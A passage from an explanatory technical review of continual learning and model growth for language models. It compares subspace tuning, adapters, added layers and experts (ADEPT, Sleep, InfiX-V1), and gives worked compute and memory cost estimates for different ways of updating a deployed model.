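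In one other case, an earlier-generation 7-billion-parameter model could not fit a science task until Chavan and colleagues lowered the protected share to 90%. Subspace tuning also helped that model much less, losing about 5 to 6 points across three tasks while ordinary fine-tuning lost 5.5 to 11.

Two things weaken the comparison in the table. Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage over two passes through the data than over five, with losses of 16 to 27 points on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Chavan and colleagues did not fully tune the learning rate for each method, and a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

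Adam also complicates subspace tuning. If the method restricts the gradient instead of the final step, Adam's rescaling moves much of the update back into the protected directions. In a test on a small model, 69% of the total change ended up in those directions.

The restriction protects what the model knew at the start better than what it learned last. Unless the method recalculates the protected directions during training, each later task changes the model along the same few unprotected directions. Chavan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on financial, pathology and science questions in turn and found that it kept most of what it gained on each subject. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 28 points on pathology and 18 points on science while the model learned finance. Three tasks are too few to show when the unprotected directions would run out, and the researchers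 name longer sequences as an important next test.

### Knowledge that is hidden but not lost

The losses in the Qwen3 models raise further doubt about whether they ran out of capacity. In the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 36.6% on the programming test and from 85.8% to 26.8% on the instruction-following test. Chavan and colleagues report that fine-tuned models often stopped producing code that compiles or answers in the requested format. A model can fail such tests because the form of its output has changed, even if it retains the knowledge needed to program.

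Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, show how this can happen to stored facts. They trained a small language model on facts, such as home towns, about invented people in two groups, A and B. The possible answers for the two groups did not overlap. The model then learned about new people whose answers all came from B's set. Its recall of group A collapsed early, before it had learned the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered, although the new data contained nothing about A, before slowly declining.

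The collapse came from a change that all the old facts shared. Suppose the model, asked for the home town of someone in group A, scores Boston 5, Denver 3 and Lima 4, where only Lima belongs to B's set. Learning the new people raises the score of every answer in B's set by 2, so Lima now has the highest score, 6. Boston still scores higher than Denver, so the model has kept the fact, and subtracting the common shift makes Boston the top answer again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the trained model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

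The recovery depends on normalisation, which takes the numbers that summarise each input and rescales them to a fixed overall size. A larger common shift leaves less of that size for what distinguishes one person from another. At first this helps the model, because its guesses about the new people are wrong. Once it has learned them individually, the shift hinders it and training reverses the shift. In a simplified model without normalisation, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

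Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a released language model with about a billion parameters. When the new facts were about invented people with random answers, recall of the old facts recovered. When they were about real products and their makers, recall of the old facts kept declining, even after the model had learned every new one. The kind of product gives a hint about its maker, so the shared change stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. Even in this case, subtracting the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, though it also lowered recall of the new ones. Subtracting a random direction of the same size restored none of the old facts.

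Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and they call their simplified model deliberately extreme. A hidden fact is as useless to a user as a lost one until something brings it back. But if the model still holds the fact, adding parameters is not the obvious way to fix this.

Pretrained robot-control models seem to behave similarly. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports that old skills that appeared lost after later training returned after a few steps of fine-tuning. Pretraining also reduced the replay data these models needed. With 2% of each task's data stored for replay, their success on old tasks fell by 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models trained from scratch. With 0.2%, every model forgot nearly everything. Elastic weight consolidation barely helped.

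### Adding layers

Extra parameters don't automatically protect old knowledge. LoRA, a widely used adapter, freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices to it. When Marek and colleagues moved a 205-million-parameter model from general web text to mathematics, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. In Han and colleagues' tests on Korean, LoRA reduced forgetting by 12% and learning by 27%.

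LLaMA Pro (Wu et al., 2024) adds whole layers spaced evenly through the model and trains only those, keeping the original layers frozen. Text of the kind the model learned earlier also passes through the new layers, so the model can still forget, as it can with LoRA.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, argue that the position of the new layers matters. Their method works as follows:

1. It removes each layer in turn and measures how much the loss rises on a few hundred general-knowledge questions. In the models they tested, the early layers mattered most.
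2. It copies the layers that matter least, usually four. A layer in a transformer, the standard design of language models, adds its result to its input. The method sets the copy's final weights to zero, so at first the copy adds nothing.
3. It trains the copies on the new text at different speeds. A group of weights with importance $I$ for general knowledge gets the learning rate $2(1-I)$ times the normal one, so importance 0.9 gives a fifth of the normal rate and importance 0.1 gives 1.8 times the normal rate. The method recalculates the importance every 500 steps.

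Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 16 billion tokens of medical text. In the table, MMLU is a general test covering many subjects in English, and MMCU-Medical is a medical test in Chinese.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: general | Qwen3-8B: medical | Llama3-8B: general | Llama3-8B: medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.9% | 86.5% | 65.3% | 46.3% |
| All weights trained | 74.1% | 87.7% | 59.2% | 66.6% |
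| All weights, with replay | 74.5% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 65.8% |
| LoRA | 76.6% | 86.7% | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| LLaMA Pro | 76.6% | 87.2% | 64.2% | 54.0% |
| ADEPT | 76.8% | 89.8% | 65.2% | 67.0% |

LLaMA Pro kept most of Llama3's general knowledge but gained only 7.7 points on the medical test, compared with 20.3 for ordinary training. ADEPT gained 20.7 points with the same number of added layers, eight, chosen because Llama3's Chinese was poor. Adding capacity was therefore not enough, and most of the difference came from where the new layers were placed and how they were trained.

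The table doesn't show that Llama3 needed new layers, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare ADEPT with a penalty on changed predictions or a restriction on the update, either of which can protect a model of fixed size. Their replay mixed in 1.9 billion tokens of general text, which the model was trained to predict as usual. Marek and colleagues found that this kind of replay, using general text from another model's training data, made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget more than ordinary fine-tuning did, while a penalty on changed predictions for the same text almost stopped the forgetting. The few hundred questions that ADEPT uses to find important layers come from the development sets of the same two benchmarks that measure its general knowledge, though Zhang and colleagues report that ADEPT also worked when it used ordinary pretraining text instead.

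To measure the effect of adding layers, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method. They trained the selected layers of a 1.7-billion-parameter model directly, without copying them. This version scored 57.3% on the general test and 61.6% on the medical one, compared with 62.8% and about 71% for the full method. These gaps would be strong evidence for the added layers, but the five scores reported for this version are identical, to two decimal places, to the five for LoRA on the same model. One set has probably replaced the other by mistake, so the effect of adding the layers remains uncertain.

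### Adding experts while the model "sleeps"

ADEPT expands a model once for one subject. Google's Sleep method, which Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe, repeats the expansion as new material arrives. The model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, so the fast block holds recent knowledge and the slow one older knowledge. Before the fast block changes, the method moves what it holds into the slower one:

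1. It calculates the fast block's next update from the accumulated gradients but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small expert to the slower block, with the same narrow middle as an adapter. For an input of 4,096 numbers compressed to 16, for example, this takes 131,072 weights, less than 1% of a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the fast block's planned new weights and the new expert, but not the temporary experts that the fast block collected earlier.
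4. It trains only the new expert until the student's predictions match the teacher's. This is distillation, which normally transfers knowledge from a large model to a smaller one, but here the student has the larger capacity. The training text comes from the models themselves. The student also earns a reward for continuing the teacher's texts with the same meaning and similar wording.
5. It applies the planned update, resets the fast block's temporary experts and switches on the new expert.

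With these rates, the slower block collects ten experts before it updates. The method then moves their contents to the next slower block and resets them to free the space. The slowest block has nowhere to move its experts' contents, so under this scheme it would keep growing with every transfer.

In a second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned. The method then rewards the model for texts that improve its performance when it trains on them.

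They tested the transfer stage by giving models two languages new to them, Kalamang and Manchu, and asking for translations into English. A model that only had the material in its prompt did well on each language separately but fell back to nearly its original level when given the two in sequence. With three transfer stages, the model almost matched its single-language results. The test rules out a simple loss of the earlier language, but a sequence of two languages is short.

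The full method also absorbed facts from 200 text passages. Without access to the passages, the original model answered 31.9% of the questions about them correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 32.0%, the transfer stage without dreaming 36.2%, and the full method 46.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from dreaming, in which the model practises on text it wrote itself, and this does not require growing the network.

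Only one experiment isolates the effect of the added experts. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 79.2%, 69.0% and 46.1% with the full transfer stage, and 78.2%, 67.9% and 44.9% without the added experts. When Behrouz and colleagues added the experts to a simpler distillation method, its scores rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points. The gains are consistent but small. Two of the sets have 30 problems each, so with 16 attempts per problem, one point is about five answers out of 480. The experiment measured mathematical reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the experts reduced forgetting.

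Behrouz and colleagues also note that changing a network's size during training is awkward to program. They suggest creating the experts at the start and masking them until they are needed, as with the masked wide network that computes the same thing as a progressive network. They compare this to the brain, which they say has a large but fixed capacity and learns by forming new connections. Their ablation compares the method with and without the extra experts, but not with a model that can train all of them from the first step, so it doesn't show whether waiting to switch them on helps.

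## Which approach costs less to train, store and run?

With experts that exist from the start but stay masked, as Behrouz and colleagues suggest, a model takes up its final amount of memory from the first day but spends no compute on the masked experts. Growth can therefore save money even if it makes no difference to what a network learns. Whether it does depends on five costs:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a language model, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, estimate it as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters that process each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. A search for where to grow, such as Xu and Zhu's, adds to this cost.
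- Memory during training has to hold more than the weights. With the Adam optimiser, every weight that is learning also needs a gradient and two running averages, so it takes up four numbers. A frozen weight takes up one.
- Storage is the space for the finished weights and for any masks or old examples the method keeps.
- Compute per answer is about $2N$ operations for every token the model reads or writes. This is a third of the cost of training on that token, because the model doesn't have to calculate gradients.
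- Engineering work is the time people spend building, tuning and repairing the system.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to running time. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) point out that this count leaves out the time a machine spends moving data, and that some kinds of work are easier to divide among processors than others. Jin and Li found that each update of their growing network took about 1.2 times as long as in an ordinary network with the same number of active units. When they put starved units to sleep instead of deleting them, they saved compute but not storage, and the stored network was 1.1 to 1.8 times the size of the original.

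### Wider layers, more layers or more experts

Doubling the width of a network's dense hidden layers roughly quadruples the number of weights between them, because there are twice as many units and each receives twice as many inputs. Two layers of 4,096 units have 16.8 million weights between them, and two layers of 8,192 have 67.1 million. Every weight is used for every answer, so compute per answer quadruples too. The increase is smaller when only one of two connected layers is widened. When Jin and Li made three hidden layers four times as wide, the number of weights rose 6.4 times instead of 16, because most of the small network's weights were connected to the 784 input pixels.

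Adding experts to a layer increases storage but adds little compute per token. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router picks 6 for each token. Adding 64 more doubles the storage the experts need, but each token still passes through only 6.

| Change to the network | Stored weights | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the width of dense hidden layers | ×4 | ×4 |
| Twice as many layers | ×2 | ×2 |
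| Twice as many experts, same number used per token | ×2 | about the same |
| Same experts, twice as many used per token | the same | ×2 |
| Twice as many experts, twice as many used per token | ×2 | ×2 |

*InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report by InfiX AI, describes a language model with 209.6 billion parameters that uses only 14.4 billion of them for each token. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 419 GB, but it needs as much compute per token as a dense model of 29 GB. The machines that run it must still hold all 419 GB, because any token may need any expert. Tokens must also travel between the processors that hold the experts. InfiX AI wrote its own software to both balance the work across processors and reduce this traffic, which made training about 8% more efficient than balancing the work alone.

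Engineers can also convert a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, a process called upcycling. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes an upcycling method built into a software library for training large models. The method splits the middle units of a dense block into two halves, makes two copies of each half and treats the four pieces as experts. It sets the router's weights so that the router always picks one copy of each half. The model then computes the same output as before, with twice as many weights in the block and about the same compute per token.

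### A language model that grew four times

The strongest large-scale evidence that growth saves compute comes from the pretraining of InfiX-V1, on 13.36 trillion tokens. Along the way, InfiX AI enlarged the model four times:

1. It let each token use more experts.
2. It added layers by stacking the lower part of one copy of the model and the upper part of another.
3. It added experts by copying the busiest ones with a little noise.
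4. It increased the number of experts per token again.

InfiX AI grows networks because a fixed size makes the best use of compute at only one point in training. By a widely used rule from 2022, a model of $N$ parameters should train on about $20N$ tokens, which takes $6N \times 20N = 120N^2$ operations. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches this point after 20 billion tokens. If it continues to 2 trillion tokens, it uses 100 times as much compute, and by the same rule that compute would have been better used to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. But the larger model would have been too large at the start, when the small one learned with less compute.

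To measure the saving, InfiX AI compared models trained at full size from the beginning with models that started with two thirds of the layers and grew to the same final size. The final models had 1.4 billion and 3 billion parameters. The comparison includes the compute spent before growth. InfiX AI fitted a curve to the lowest losses at each amount of compute $C$ and got $2.426\,C^{-0.0597}$ for training from scratch and $2.394\,C^{-0.0597}$ for growth. Setting the two losses equal gives

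$$\frac{C_{\text{grown}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}} = \left(\frac{2.394}{2.426}\right)^{1/0.0597} \approx 0.80,$$

so the growing model needs about 20% less compute to reach the same loss.

This saving is sensitive to small errors in the loss gap. At equal compute, the grown model's loss is only 1.3% lower, but loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the true gap were 0.8%, the saving would be 13%, and if it were 1.8%, the saving would be 26%. InfiX AI also gave both curves the same exponent, so the calculated saving is the same at every compute budget. The final model uses 33 times as many parameters per token as the largest test model, and InfiX AI did not train a fixed-size model at that scale.

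Adding layers helped much more than making the model wider. In a model with 16 billion parameters, adding layers raised the average score on 11 benchmarks by 4.8 points over the same model without growth, at equal training compute. Widening the model from 64 to 72 experts, and from 6 to 8 experts per token, raised the score by 0.7 points over the same baseline. Adding more experts than this brought a larger gain, but only after many more training tokens. The deeper model had 43 layers instead of 27, so each answer took about 60% more compute. The test doesn't show whether a model with 43 layers from the start would have done as well.

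The finished model averaged 80.6% on 23 benchmarks, close to the 80.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses more than three times as many parameters per token. By InfiX AI's own measure, the model achieved about 8 times as much capability per unit of compute as the next most efficient model in its comparison. Growing the network can explain only part of this advantage. Even if each of the four enlargements had saved 20%, total compute would have fallen to $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of what it would otherwise have been, a 2.4-fold reduction. The rest of the advantage must come from the data, the architecture and other training choices, or from the measure itself, which assumes that each extra point takes more compute than the last.

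None of this is evidence about forgetting. InfiX AI chose in advance to train on harder and more varied data as the model grew, and did not report how well the model retained what it had learned at each earlier stage.

### Starting small and finishing large

Other researchers disagree about how much staged growth saves. Kaddour and colleagues tested layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then repeatedly doubles its depth by copying its layers. They gave every method the same training time on the same kind of processor and set the learning rate to reach its final low value exactly at the end of that time. Otherwise, a method can seem faster only because the ordinary model is still partway through its learning-rate schedule.

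In one experiment, T5-Base, a language model, was trained with and without stacking and scored by how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. After 6 hours, the stacked model scored 38.9 and the ordinary one 34.2. After 12 hours the scores were 39.2 and 38.3, and after 24 hours the ordinary model led by 39.5 to 38.9. The final size was the same for every training time, so the stacked model probably lost its lead because a head start matters less when there is time to train the full model properly.

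Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, reports a much larger saving than InfiX AI. Bu trained a model with a single layer and 0.27 billion parameters for the first 80% of the steps, then expanded it to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters for the rest. Compute is proportional to size times steps, so the run needed

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.27 + 0.2 \times 7}{7} \approx 23\%$$

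of the compute of training the large model throughout. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the large model's. As a control for a smaller 12-layer model, Bu trained the full-size network from scratch for only the last 20% of the steps, with a complete learning-rate schedule. It ended with a clearly higher loss, so the grown model had kept something useful from its first stage.

Bu's one-layer model takes so little compute that 87% of the run's compute comes after the expansion, even though the expansion waits until 80% of the steps. This agrees with Wang, Ding and colleagues, who found that growing very late does worse than training from scratch with the same total compute. They recommend spending at least roughly as much compute after growth as before it.

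Bu's recipe would be harder to use in a model that people rely on. New layers that started with random weights or as copies of existing layers learned fastest, but they made the loss jump when they were added. Layers that add nothing at first avoid the jump, though they can slow later learning. A temporary jump is harmless in pretraining, but someone growing a deployed model would have to keep the old version running until the new one recovered, or accept slower learning.

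*Beyond Sunk Costs* also shows how much the result depends on whether the compute used to train the first model is counted. Wang, Ding and colleagues grew a well-trained model from 3 to 6 billion parameters. With the same additional compute, the best grown model averaged 49.0% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 38.8% for a model trained from scratch. But when they also counted the grown model's earlier training, it was usually only about as good as the model trained from scratch, or slightly better. Their largest run, which grew a model from 17 to 70 billion parameters, scored 10.6% higher than a model trained from scratch, but that comparison leaves out the compute used before the growth.

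A developer who already has a trained model can reasonably leave out the compute used to train it. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) gives another example of reuse, training a dense 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion further tokens. Adding experts first gave a loss 1.1% lower than continuing with the dense model. Upcycling also beat training from scratch when the training budget was much smaller than the original one, but the experiments leave open whether it would on a larger budget.

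*Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) is the closest of these methods to continual learning. At each stage, it trains the new layers with the old ones frozen, then trains the whole model on harder text. This improved results on knowledge tests in models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 20 billion tokens. Because each stage ends by training all the weights, the method can still overwrite older knowledge.

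### A smaller network that took longer to train

Growth produced a smaller network but slowed training in *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* (2026). Mounir, Douka and colleagues trained networks to identify the movements people were imagining, using 12 datasets of EEG recordings, which are electrical signals measured on the scalp. Every five passes through the data, the growth method calculated which new filters would lower the loss most, discarded the weak candidates and tried the rest at several strengths. If the best strength was zero, it added nothing.

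The method worked best on a standard network called ShallowFBCSPNet, which normally has 40 filters in its first layer. The growing version started with 8 and typically ended with 26. When Mounir and colleagues trained and tested on recordings from the same session, the growing version scored 2.9 points higher than the standard network with 57% as many parameters. However, a training run took 22 seconds instead of 14. Each run includes up to 39 attempts to grow the network, and each attempt takes time, though three out of four added nothing. Some of the extra time may come from differences in code, because the researchers rewrote the network to make it grow.

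The smaller network's longer training saves time overall if people use the network enough. If the standard network takes 1 millisecond per answer and the smaller one takes 0.57, the smaller one makes up for its 8 extra seconds of training after about 19,000 answers. It never does so if it needs retraining for every session and gives only a few hundred answers in each.

The other two networks did not benefit in the same way. One grew to its full standard width in 78% of runs, so growing it saved little, and it gained at most 1.2 points. For the third, Mounir and colleagues' code could not handle a step that shrinks the signal between layers, so they had to grow a shallower architecture, which scored 3.6 to 7.3 points below the standard one. Parameter counts don't reflect this engineering limitation. Even the 2.9-point gain is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds, 4.4 points,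 and appears only in the average over 324 people.

### Ten updates

To compare ways of updating a model, suppose a language model with 10 billion parameters has been trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each of ten updates then brings 100 billion new training tokens and requires 1 billion more parameters. After each update, the model processes 1 trillion tokens for its users. Assume that the model uses all its parameters for every answer and that all methods are equally accurate. One unit of compute is the amount used in the first training run.

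| | Wide network from the start | One module added per update | Retraining on all data at every update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Training for ten updates | 2.0 | 1.6 | 24.9 |
| Answering users | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Total compute | 10.7 | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| Numbers in memory at the last update | 80 billion | 23 billion | 80 billion |
| Final parameters | 20 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |
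| Old text to keep | none | none | all |

The wide network has 20 billion parameters from the start, so its first run takes twice as much compute as the growing network's, and each update takes 0.2 units. The growing network has $10+k$ billion parameters at update $k$ and processes only the new text. Retraining uses a network of the same size on all the text so far, which takes $(10+k)^2/100$ units. In the last update, the growing network has 19 billion frozen weights and 1 billion that are learning. Each learning weight requires four numbers in memory, so the total is 19 + 4 = 23 billion numbers, ignoring the temporary results of each batch.

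The assumption about size favours growth, since the wide network includes 10 billion parameters that it doesn't need at first. If the original model already had enough spare capacity, as the fine-tuning experiments suggest for some large language models, the engineer could keep it at 10 billion parameters. Training would then take 2.0 units and answering 3.3, less than with added modules. If the engineer guessed far too high and started with 40 billion, training would take 8.0 units and answering 13.3.

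Protecting old knowledge also takes compute, which the table leaves out. If the wide network replayed one old token for every new one, its updates would take 4.0 units instead of 2.0. Frozen modules may avoid most of this extra compute, but their router or classifier still needs protecting. Other safeguards can be demanding too. Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023) found in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?* that some methods for learning new classes needed more compute than training from scratch.

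The assumption of equal accuracy disadvantages retraining the most, because training on all the data at once gave the best accuracy in most of the experiments that included it. Retraining may therefore be worth the extra computation. Retraining less often also reduces the computation. A single retraining after the tenth update would take 4 units instead of 24.9, but the model would lack up to nine updates until then.

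*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps all the old data but continues training from the old model with a modified procedure. This method matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with up to 2.7 times less compute. If the same reduction applied here, the ten updates would take about 9 units of compute, still far more than training on the new text alone.

*Continual Learning* (2023), a review of applications, also notes that frequent retraining gets more expensive as data accumulates. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for comparing periodic retraining with continued training, divides 2.9 trillion tokens of web text into 114 successive crawls. If the crawls were of equal size, a model that trained on each one once would process 114 crawls' worth of text. Retraining from scratch after every crawl would mean processing $1 + 2 + \dots + 114 = 6{,}555$ crawls' worth,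 or 57.5 times as much, even if the model stayed the same size.

### How developers update models in 2026

There is little public evidence of how developers keep deployed models up to date. According to *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, companies commonly retrain from scratch because they are reluctant to lose performance, but the paper's source for this is from 2022.

InfiX AI compared its model with two DeepSeek releases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0731 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 1017. The last four digits appear to be dates, 31 July and 17 October, which would put the releases about eleven weeks apart. The later release scored 77.0% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, up from 57.5% for the earlier one. The labels don't show whether DeepSeek continued training the old weights, grew the network or started again.

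InfiX AI has disclosed more about how it added abilities after pretraining. It trained separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics, programming and web search. It then merged several fine-tuned versions of the model and trained the result to imitate more than ten teacher models. This last stage took extra training but left a single network of the original size, whereas keeping the specialists as separate modules would have multiplied the storage.

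A model trained to search the web can also find facts newer than its training data. InfiX-V1 trained on code repositories collected only up to December 2025, but it can look up later changes while it answers. This moves compute from training to answering. If each search adds 10,000 tokens of web pages to an answer, and reading a token takes a third of the compute of training on it, then an update on 100 billion tokens takes as much compute as reading the results of 30 million searches. If the model makes fewer searches than that between updates, looking facts up takes less compute than training them in, and it requires no new parameters.
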